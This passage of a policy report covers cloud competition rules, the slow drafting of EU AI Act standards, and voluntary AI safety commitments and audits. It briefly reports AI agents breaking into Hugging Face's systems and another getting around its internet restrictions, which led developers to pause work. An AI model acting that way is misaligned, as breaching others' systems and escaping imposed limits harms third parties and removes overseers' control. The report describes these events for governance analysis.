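Britain has a similar regime but was slow to use it. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate "critical third parties", and financial regulators can then set rules for them and ultimately restrict the services they provide to financial firms. Companies have no duties under the regime until the Treasury designates them. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025, and that October an AWS outage disrupted Lloyds Bank and the tax authority's website. By January 2026 the Treasury still had not designated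 any company, and a parliamentary committee urged it to designate the major cloud and AI providers by the end of the year.

### The right to switch

The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers a right to switch providers since September 2025. A provider can require no more than two months' notice and normally has 30 days to complete the move. Until 12 January 2027 it can charge no more than its own costs for the switch, and from that date switching must be free. Providers can still pass on the cost of moving data between clouds when a customer uses two at once.

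Cloud companies began cutting fees early. Google dropped its fees for departing customers on 11 January 2024, the day the Data Act entered into force, and Amazon and Microsoft followed within about two months. The Act was probably not the only cause, because all three dropped the fees worldwide and British regulators were investigating the same fees.

Later changes are easier to trace to the Data Act. In September 2025, when its switching rules began to apply, Microsoft capped its standard charges for moving data between clouds at cost, in both the EU and the UK. AWS published a register of the data formats used in its more than 200 services. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) describes both changes as in line with the Act.

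The Act does less for customers with large, long-term contracts, because providers may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. Anthropic's promises to spend $276 billion with three cloud companies would therefore tie it to them even if moving its data were free. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, warned in its 2023 *Cloud services market study final report* that discounts for committed spending could push customers towards a single provider. But the CMA concluded in 2025 that rivals could profitably compete against these agreements and that they did not harm competition in their current form.

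### Britain's bargain with Amazon and Microsoft

Ofcom's study led to the CMA inquiry, which ended in July 2025. The inquiry group found that egress fees and technical barriers were harming competition. It also found that Microsoft charged AWS and Google higher wholesale prices for some software than it charged its own cloud customers. That makes programs such as Windows Server more expensive to run on a rival's cloud.

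The group could have imposed remedies itself, as the law firm Macfarlanes points out in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. Instead it recommended that the CMA's board investigate whether to give AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services. A recent law on digital markets created this status, which would let the CMA write binding rules for each company. The group called its recommendations the only effective way to deal with all the problems it had found.

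The board did not follow this advice. In March 2026 it accepted voluntary changes from both companies, which it expected to bring results sooner, and kept the formal investigation in reserve. It also had to take account of the government's instruction to use the new powers "proportionately and collaboratively" and to promote growth. The CMA's chair, Doug Gurr, who once ran Amazon's British business, took no part in the decision.

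| | Before the deal | After the deal (UK customers) |
|---|---|---|
| **Free data transfer when leaving AWS** | 90 days | 180 days |
| **Free data transfer when leaving Microsoft** | 60 days, on its standard network | 180 days, including its faster premium network |
| **Dropping a single Microsoft service** | Did not qualify for free transfer | Qualifies |
| **Moving data between clouds used together** | Microsoft charged cost on its standard network | AWS charges cost; Microsoft also charges cost on its premium network |
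| **Legal status** | Company policy | A term in the customer's contract |

Many of these changes apply only to British customers. This is good evidence that the CMA caused them, because a company responding to market demand would have had little reason to limit the changes to Britain. The evidence that the CMA caused the new direct links between the companies' data centres and those of their rivals is weaker, because AWS and Microsoft planned to offer these links in many countries. Customers may also have wanted them anyway, especially after the 2025 outage.

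Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, called the board's decision "perfectly sensible and pragmatic", according to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud provider, warned that voluntary commitments are difficult to enforce. The CMA cannot fine a company for breaking them. Putting the terms in contracts partly solves this, because a customer could sue AWS for charging a fee that its contract rules out, though not over a promise to keep improving technical compatibility.

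The companies gave up least where the most money was probably at stake. The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's software prices, so in May 2026 it opened a formal investigation into the company's business software. Around that time, Microsoft let customers use licences they already owned on AWS's managed database service. In Computer Weekly's *The UK cannot afford a box-ticking solution to cloud dominance*, Nicky Stewart of the Open Cloud Coalition, a group of Microsoft's cloud competitors, called this a tactic to narrow the investigation. Whatever its motive, Microsoft seems to have made a concession under the prospect of binding rules that it had not made in the earlier talks.

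In October the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software. Consultation has closed, and the final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026). Microsoft disputes the findings. It also welcomed what it called the CMA's acknowledgement that its position in cloud "does not justify" designation, according to The Indian Express's *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip*. But the CMA said in its announcement that it was keeping a formal cloud investigation under review and that both companies had more to do. *Business software and cloud services* (2026) reports that on 19 November the CMA asked cloud developers for evidence about two remaining obstacles. One is how systems check users' identities across clouds, and the other is Kubernetes, a widely used tool for running software on many machines.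 The next progress report is due in spring 2027.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act puts duties on "gatekeepers", the large platforms that businesses need in order to reach their customers, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether AWS and Microsoft Azure should count as gatekeepers (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). In a third investigation, it is examining whether the Act's duties, which legislators wrote mainly with consumer platforms in mind, suit cloud computing.

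Neither Amazon's nor Microsoft's cloud service meets the Act's numerical thresholds, but in June 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that both should be designated. It cited their entrenched customers and high switching costs (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). AWS replied that the European market was competitive and that the regulations overlapped. Microsoft complained that regulators were ignoring Google's growth.

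In October, Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* said a final decision was expected in November. CNA's report of 30 November, which relied on two anonymous sources, said the Commission would designate both companies' cloud services within weeks and add new conditions. The Commission had announced no decision by early December. After designation, the companies would have six months to comply, so the Act is unlikely to change how they run their clouds before mid-2027 unless they comply early.

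The Commission's language may make the decision harder to defend in Washington. Virkkunen said in June that fair cloud markets would "secure Europe's tech sovereignty". Competition law is supposed to treat companies alike wherever they come from, and President Trump already objects to how the EU uses the Act.

### The European cloud certificate, draft by draft

The dispute over sovereignty starts with the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities order American companies to hand over data even if they store it abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the US government without France's agreement, though he said this had never happened.

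In 2019 the European Commission asked ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to design a security certificate for cloud services. ENISA's first draft, in December 2020, had three levels of security and no limits on who could own a provider.

France wanted to limit foreign control of cloud providers. Its national certificate, SecNumCloud, caps each non-European shareholder's stake in a provider at 24% and their combined stake at 39%. A draft European certificate that leaked in 2022 reserved its highest level for companies with headquarters in the EU and no foreign control. American providers and their trade groups called this discrimination. The Netherlands, Ireland, Sweden and several other countries also objected, while Italy and Spain sided with France.

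The May 2023 draft compromised by splitting the highest level in two and applying the ownership rules only to the upper part. Amazon, Google or Microsoft could have reached the upper part only as a minority partner in a European company. In March 2024 a new draft dropped the ownership rules. Providers would only have to disclose where they kept data and which countries' laws applied to it. Eighteen European companies, including Airbus, Orange and Deutsche Telekom, asked for the rules back. Orange and Deutsche Telekom sell cloud services, so they stood to gain from excluding American competitors, but Airbus is mainly a customer.

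American companies got the result they wanted, but their lobbying may not have been decisive. The Commission needed support from national governments to adopt the certificate, and several of them had their own reasons to oppose the ownership rules, such as a general preference for open trade. When the Commission proposed replacing the underlying cybersecurity law in January 2026, it still had not adopted any version of the certificate.

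The French certificate had more effect, because France requires its ministries to use certified services for especially sensitive data. Google licensed its technology to S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, and S3NS obtained the certificate in December 2025. Orange and Capgemini set up another company, Bleu, to run Microsoft's services. The French government changed who owns and operates part of the cloud by deciding what it would buy. AWS opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026, with its own staff and infrastructure. Amazon still owns it, so it would not have met the 2022 draft's conditions.

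The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act now also covers sovereignty. The Commission plans to use it, among other things, to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to set common rules for how public bodies buy cloud services. If those rules limit foreign ownership, adopting them will require votes from some of the governments that opposed such limits in the certificate.

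### Cloud companies as investors in AI developers

Competition authorities have mostly examined the cloud companies' investments in frontier developers under merger law, where the test is whether the investor has gained control or significant influence. In 2024 and 2025 the CMA decided that it could not review three of the largest partnerships as mergers. It found that Google had not gained enough influence over Anthropic, that Anthropic's British business was too small for Amazon's investment to qualify, and that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it.

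Merger law was poorly suited to this problem, because spending commitments like Anthropic's can tie a developer to a cloud company that has little formal control over it. The FTC's staff report on such partnerships imposed no duties.

The cloud investigations examined the same partnerships from the customer's side and reached different conclusions about their importance. In July 2025 the CMA found that AI played a limited role in customers' choice of cloud, though it expected this to change. Eleven months later the Commission called the AI tools and partnerships of AWS and Azure a "decisive factor" in cloud purchasing. The market may have changed that quickly, but the Commission's finding is preliminary, and the Commission was arguing for designation.

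Both regulators' remedies aim to make it easier for customers to switch cloud providers, and neither regulator has proposed separating the cloud companies from the developers they invest in. Easier switching could conflict with using the cloud to enforce AI safety rules, because a provider that cuts off a dangerous customer achieves less if the customer can move to a rival within a month. For now this matters mainly for smaller developers, because few providers have enough spare chips for a frontier training run.

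## Can legislatures direct the bodies that write technical standards?

Volunteers on a committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations, write much of the technical detail of the AI Act, and the European Commission cannot fine them as it can fine OpenAI or Microsoft. The committee's standards cover high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to run a power grid. Frontier developers have the Code of Practice instead, but businesses that build high-risk systems on their models will find it much harder to prove compliance without the standards.

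The committee missed its deadlines. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules and gave the missing standards as a reason.

### How a technical document gains legal force

Since 1985, EU legislators have set "essential requirements", such as toy safety, and private bodies have worked out the details in standards. The European Commission requested about 3,650 of the 27,000 European standards in force, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere evitar que China domine el diseño de los estándares técnicos* (2026).

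| Step | Who decides | What the Commission can do if it is dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| **Request** | The Commission, after national governments vote; CEN and CENELEC may decline | Revise the request, or write its own rules if they decline |
| **Drafting** | Experts on the committee, by consensus | Comment on drafts and explain the law |
| **Approval** | National standards bodies | Nothing directly |
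| **Assessment** | The Commission | Refuse to cite the standard |
| **Citation in the Official Journal** | The Commission | Restrict or withdraw the citation after a formal objection |

The European Commission first asked for AI standards in 2023, before the AI Act was final, and revised its request in 2025. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, appoint its experts. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21 as observers. They attend meetings and explain what the Act requires, but they have no vote and do not draft.

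A finished draft goes to an "enquiry", where the public can comment and the national bodies vote. A second, formal vote normally follows. Companies have no vote at either stage, though their employees sit on the national committees that decide how each country votes.

The Commission then checks the standard against criteria that include whether the requirements are clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices and whether someone else could repeat the tests. It may reject a standard that does not satisfy the Act, but it says it otherwise has no power to interfere with the technical content. If it approves the standard, it publishes a reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The law then presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, in which case the Commission decides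 whether to keep the reference.

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies decline its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, and if it expects no suitable standard within a reasonable time. National governments have to approve the text. Common specifications are slightly more binding than standards, because a company that departs from them must show that its own method is at least as good.

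In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman it had no plans to use this power, although the standards were already late. It said it valued the consensus behind standards and might publish guidance to fill the gaps. Staffing may have been another reason, since the Commission had needed about a dozen officials to review the drafts a year earlier, and writing replacements would have taken far more work.

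### The first standard

The Commission extended the original request's deadline from 30 April 2025 to August, and CEN and CENELEC missed that date too. In October 2025 they adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure. If a draft passed the enquiry, they could publish it without the formal vote and deal with any comments in the next edition, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This would save months, but a country that voted yes while asking for corrections would have to wait for them until the next edition.

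CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. They seem not to have used the shortcut, because iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* records a formal vote that closed in June. The Commission's decision citing the standard took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The assessment and citation therefore took about three months, a small part of the total delay.

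EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work, keeps records and controls changes to its products. Its effect is narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests when it says, "This standard changes everything." Suppose Brightwell, an invented company, sells software that ranks job applicants. If Brightwell follows EN 18286, regulators must presume that its quality management satisfies Article 17 of the Act. They need not presume that its rankings are accurate or that it trained the software on suitable data, neither of which good record-keeping guarantees.

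The other standards are further behind. The draft on risk management, probably the most important, went to enquiry in May 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows. The cybersecurity draft went to enquiry the same month, more than eight months late, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the planned publication date. The draft on logging, the records a system keeps of its own operation, was fifteen months late, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives a publication date of the end of May 2027. If the Commission again takes three months to cite it, companies will have about three months to adopt it before the first high-risk rules apply.

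### Why the standards were late

The schedule was unrealistic from the start. A European standard takes six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, but the first request allowed about two. Legislators were also still negotiating the Act during the first year of work, so the experts were drafting standards for requirements that could change.

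The drafts also had problems of substance. When the Commission reviewed them all in February 2025, it objected to how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each covered. JTC 21 could not save time by adopting the best-known international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, because the Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17. ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act use the word "risk" differently. International management standards usually treat a risk as something that could stop an organisation from meeting its objectives, while the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. If Brightwell's software unfairly rejects older applicants, the first approach focuses on possible lawsuits against Brightwell, and the second on the applicants.

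Some of the questions may have no technical answer. Engineers can agree on how to test whether a plug overheats, but deciding how often a hiring system may wrongly reject a qualified applicant is partly a political choice. Legislators left such choices to a committee that works by consensus.

### From late standards to a later law

Most of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in products such as lifts or medical devices. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the delay is meant to allow time for standards and other support measures.

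The amendment's preamble, as published by the Council of the European Union (2026), cites "the delayed preparation of standards" and delays in setting up national supervision of the rules, which were the fault of governments. The Commission was also late with its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. They were due in February 2026, and it published a draft in May. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the lack of final guidance and standards was making the August deadline unrealistic for many businesses.

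The lack of standards did not legally require a postponement. Companies may prove compliance with the Act in other ways, and the Commission could have started on common specifications in 2025. Large companies could probably have coped with either option, but a small company like Brightwell would have had to work out for itself what "accurate" means and hope that regulators agreed.

Critics of the technology industry suspect that companies wanted the delay, and companies did use it. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly asked the EU to pause the Act's main duties for two years. A Commission spokesman ruled out a pause, but in November the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission had uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the Act. The companies did not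 get everything they asked for, because the Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules by only 12 to 16 months and left the duties on frontier models unchanged.

There is no public evidence that companies slowed the drafting on purpose, and the short timetable and rejected drafts are enough to explain the delay. But the committee's minutes are confidential, so outsiders would have trouble finding such evidence if it existed. A company could also have welcomed the delay even though it left the company without standards it needed, because it gave the company more time before anyone could fine it.

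The Commission's original proposal would have given companies a reason to delay the standards. The high-risk rules would have started to apply only some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, though no later than the two dates now in the law. A company that wanted more time could have benefited if its staff prolonged the debate in JTC 21. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, which removed most of this incentive, although the EU has now shown that it will move such dates.

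### Who writes the standards

In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and 9% for civil society. It had to research members' employers itself because CEN and CENELEC do not publish them. Oracle, one of the companies taking part, has praised its own contribution to making standards "ethical, trustworthy, and accessible", according to the anonymous article *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*.

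A questionnaire by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness gave a different result. The Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two results may not conflict, because the campaigners counted members of the committee, while the questionnaire covered the working groups that do the drafting and depended on who answered. An "independent" may also be a consultant with corporate clients, and CEN and CENELEC do not require consultants to disclose their clients publicly.

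Neither count measures influence. Four organisations that receive EU funding represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in JTC 21, and some hold important positions. The small-business group, for example, chairs the working group for the standards on risk management and quality management. But none of the four can vote on a finished standard, because only national bodies can.

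Taking part in standards committees costs companies less than it costs civil society groups. An engineer at a large company can spend years on a committee as part of the job, and in return the company learns early what the rules will be. A consumer group has to pay for the same hours out of grants and needs someone who understands both machine learning and the Act. Some national standards bodies also charge a fee to take part. The Commission has funded civil society groups and small businesses to attend, but one grant-funded expert cannot attend several working groups that meet at the same time.

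Confidentiality also hurts civil society more than companies. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) warns that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. A company can win an argument in committee by supplying the most detailed text, but campaign groups usually depend on publicity, which they can't use if their expert may not reveal who proposed a weak clause.

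The Commission defends industry's role on the grounds that turning law into technical specifications takes industry expertise and that companies will be the main users of the result. This is a good argument for involving many engineers, but it doesn't justify concealing who employs them.

### What the courts decided

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made harmonised standards more like legislation. In the first case, James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin using crushed stone from another Irish company, and the floors cracked because the stone contained pyrite. The companies disagreed about whether the stone met a European standard, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the standard.

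In 2016 the court held that it could interpret the standard because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once it is cited in the Official Journal. A private body had written the standard, but at the Commission's request and under its supervision. The standard did not become compulsory, and the court held that the presumption attached to it did not settle whether the stone was good enough under the companies' contract.

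If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them. But standards bodies usually sell them to fund their work. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, mostly about toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest in knowing the law outweighed those interests and that the Commission had to disclose the standards.

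The 2024 ruling helps Brightwell read a finished standard but doesn't help campaigners find out who wrote it. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that JTC 21's membership and minutes were secret. The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, so the ruling does not apply to drafts or minutes. It also said it held no documents showing the experts' employers. Some of its officials can log in to the committee's online platform, which shows only which national body appointed each expert.

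In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the court had taken no position on minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She cannot force the Commission to agree to her requests, but on 27 November she asked it for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

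The James Elliott ruling may also have slowed the system. After it, the Commission tightened its checks on standards, partly to avoid legal challenges. Closer checking is sensible when a private document will become part of EU law, but it gives officials more reasons to send drafts back.

### The American approach

In the United States, Congress requires federal agencies to use standards written by private consensus bodies instead of their own, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. Under the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, an agency that makes an exception must explain it to the White House budget office. The law does not direct the standards bodies themselves, which remain free to choose what they work on.

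The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) coordinates this work but is not a regulator. It brings companies and researchers together, publishes guidance such as its AI Risk Management Framework, and sends staff to private committees. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. Neither NIST nor CAISI can order a company to follow a standard or order a committee to finish one.

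In 2025 NIST began writing "zero drafts" on subjects such as how to document an AI model, to speed up the work of private standards bodies. It planned to give them the drafts as a starting point, since agreeing on changes to an existing text is usually quicker than writing a new one. The bodies can still rewrite the drafts or ignore them.

State laws give some of these voluntary documents legal weight. In Texas, a company accused of breaking the state's AI law can defend itself by showing that it substantially complied with NIST's framework. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but does not specify which standards.

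A late American standard rarely delays a law, because few legal duties depend on it. The EU's high-risk rules gave JTC 21's work much more legal importance than NIST's has, which made delays much more disruptive.

### International standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. Each participating country has one vote, and a standard generally needs a two-thirds majority. A government controls its country's vote only to the extent that it controls its national standards body. The American body is a private organisation, while China's is a government agency.

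Companies often adopt international standards that no law requires. Anthropic, for example, obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025. Customers in many countries recognise such a certificate, so it can be worth more to a company than compliance with a purely European document.

These standards put pressure on Europe too. World Trade Organization rules tell governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. CEN and CENELEC also have agreements that let them adopt ISO and IEC texts, which saves years of drafting. But in questions to the Commission in December 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory objected that small companies, academics and civil society are less well represented at ISO than in Europe. It also cited research by the Commission's own scientists that found important differences between the international work and the AI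 Act. The European Commission (2025) replied in January that it wanted standards that covered every requirement of the Act, and that its request to CEN and CENELEC dealt with how they should use international work.

The Commission's later rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that it meant this. It could not make ISO change its definition of risk, but it could refuse to give the standard legal force in Europe, and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead.

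### Could the EU get standards faster?

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed new rules on standards, which Parliament and the member states still have to approve. The rules would set binding deadlines and let the Commission send requests to organisations other than the three official European ones, according to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026). They would also clarify when the Commission may write common specifications, let companies use unfinished work to help show compliance, and give companies free online access to harmonised standards.

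The Commission hopes to cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four. Even at that pace, standards for the AI Act would have arrived in May 2027, four years after the first request and nine months after most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. Legislators who want to rely on standards would have to allow for that time when they set the dates in a law, or request the standards before they have settled what the law will require, as the Commission did in 2023.

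A binding deadline would be useful only as a threat. The Commission does not employ the experts and they can leave, so a deadline would not make them agree. But if JTC 21 knew that the Commission would respond to a missed deadline by giving the work to another organisation or writing the rules itself, companies that wanted a say would have more reason to compromise. The Commission weakened that threat for AI in February 2026 when it said, after two missed deadlines, that it was not planning common specifications.

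More money would help reduce the delay. The EU could pay for full-time editors and for more experts from universities and consumer groups, who now fit the work around other jobs. Public funding would also make the committee less dependent on companies, though it would not settle disputes about how much error or unfairness the law should tolerate. Free access to standards could worsen the shortage of money, because CEN, CENELEC and their national members would lose sales.

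The Commission will have to decide early in 2027 whether to carry out its threat. Common specifications on risk management would need drafting, consultation and a vote by national governments, and companies would then need time to adopt them. If the Commission waits to see whether JTC 21 finishes its standard, it may have neither a standard nor common specifications when the high-risk rules begin to apply in December.

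## Do voluntary accords and private auditors bind AI developers?

Even a finished standard changes little unless someone checks that companies follow it. Frontier developers have mostly arranged their own oversight, by promising governments that they will take certain precautions and by inviting outsiders to examine their models. The promises have no legal force, and the outsiders depend on the developer for access and sometimes for payment.

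### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. These included having outside experts attack their models to find weaknesses, protecting model weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. According to OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, the companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

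In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using documents each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

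A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies had not promised to publish details of their security, and a company with good security has reason to keep those details private. High scores are just as hard to interpret, because a company may already have been doing what it promised. OpenAI, for example, had hired outsiders to attack GPT-4 before it promised the White House anything. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether the commitment changed what they did.

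At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised that in extreme cases they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had published no framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, which the Seoul commitments drew on. The summit probably had the most effect, if any, on companies such as Meta and Amazon, which published their frameworks afterwards.

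*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria modelled on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers say may be natural in such a young field. They were more concerned that the commitments were too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them. This vagueness now matters legally too, because the state laws on frontier AI penalise large developers for breaking their own frameworks, and a developer is less likely to break a vague commitment than a specific one.

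### A dropped promise and several pauses

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change is understandable, because a company that stops alone may lose the market to less careful rivals. But it is hard to reconcile with the commitments Anthropic signed in Seoul, which nobody could enforce. California's SB 53 was already in force but did not prevent the change, because the law allows a developer to rewrite its framework.

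Developers paused some work that summer without a government order. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions, and the company paused more work on its most capable models. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

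These pauses slowed the companies in a race they badly want to win, so voluntary restraint does affect what they do. But each company chose what to stop and when it was safe to resume. They also had commercial reasons to act, since a model that attacks strangers' servers is a legal liability and hard to sell. Pausing would test a company's promises more if the danger were still hypothetical and a rival were about to overtake the company.

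### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company agreed to:

- monitor its models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that those controls work
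- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- have an independent committee of its board oversee all this and make sure that problems are fixed

According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. The accord also doesn't specify who pays the auditor or whether anyone publishes the findings. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

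Officials and companies set dates for carrying out the accord only on 3 December. Besides the deadlines for hiring auditors and convening board committees, the companies agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will write those standards themselves.

The most concrete step linked to the accord by then was OpenAI's agreement in November to let four outside organisations examine its models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that this supported its commitments under the accord. But OpenAI would probably have signed some such agreements without the accord. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring in outside evaluators more than two weeks before the accord existed, and California had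 just sued the company, alleging that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control".

OpenAI already had a board safety committee too. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay in releasing a model, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger non-profit control of OpenAI. The accord may require more of signatories without such a committee.

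The accord has a little indirect legal force because the FTC can punish deception. A company that falsely told customers it had been audited would risk a penalty.

### Testing by agreement in Britain

Britain has no law on frontier models, and its AI Security Institute tests them only when developers agree. The institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with the US AI Safety Institute, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. That August, the American institute signed its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models before and after release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that it had given the British institute early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates.

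Developers have less reason to hide problems from the institute because it cannot fine them, which may help explain why it saw Anthropic's Mythos months before the EU did. In return for access, developers get free advice from a skilled team. But the institute cannot delay a release, even if the test results are alarming. The British government has not introduced a frontier AI bill to change this, although Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation in September 2026.

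### What American laws require of auditors

California passed two laws on private verification in September 2026, and neither requires a developer to use it. SB 813 lets a state agency approve independent verification organisations that show "expertise, independence, and documented methods". AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. A developer can turn down any verifier if it dislikes the fee, the access demanded or the plans to publish, so in practice the developer controls all three. The laws may still help customers tell a serious auditor from a poor one.

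According to Kalkar and colleagues, a pilot programme in Connecticut will approve up to five verifiers, and companies that pass an assessment can use the result to support their defence in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to seek an assessment, but also a reason to look for a lenient assessor.

Illinois will require large frontier developers to commission an audit every year from 2028 and publish a summary, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains. Developers will normally choose and pay their own auditors. The law includes a conflict-of-interest rule but doesn't require any agency to approve the auditor first. How much the auditor learns will depend on which internal records the developer hands over. Kalkar and colleagues recommend letting auditors report that they had too little evidence to judge, so that a company cannot pass by withholding documents.

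The federal FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring the very largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months. The Commerce Department would license the assessors, so it could exclude those that did poor work. State attorneys general could also see the separate yearly audit reports, not just a company's own summary.

All these schemes need some agreement on what an auditor should measure. Keith reports that Matt Schruers of CCIA wants lawmakers to settle this before they require audits, and suggests using international standards. His trade group opposes audit duties, but the problem is real. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to learn much from a test beyond the setting where it takes place. Illinois avoids much of this difficulty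 by asking whether a developer followed its own framework. An auditor can check whether Halden, the invented developer in Norland, ran the tests it promised, even if nobody knows how well those tests predict what the model will do.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

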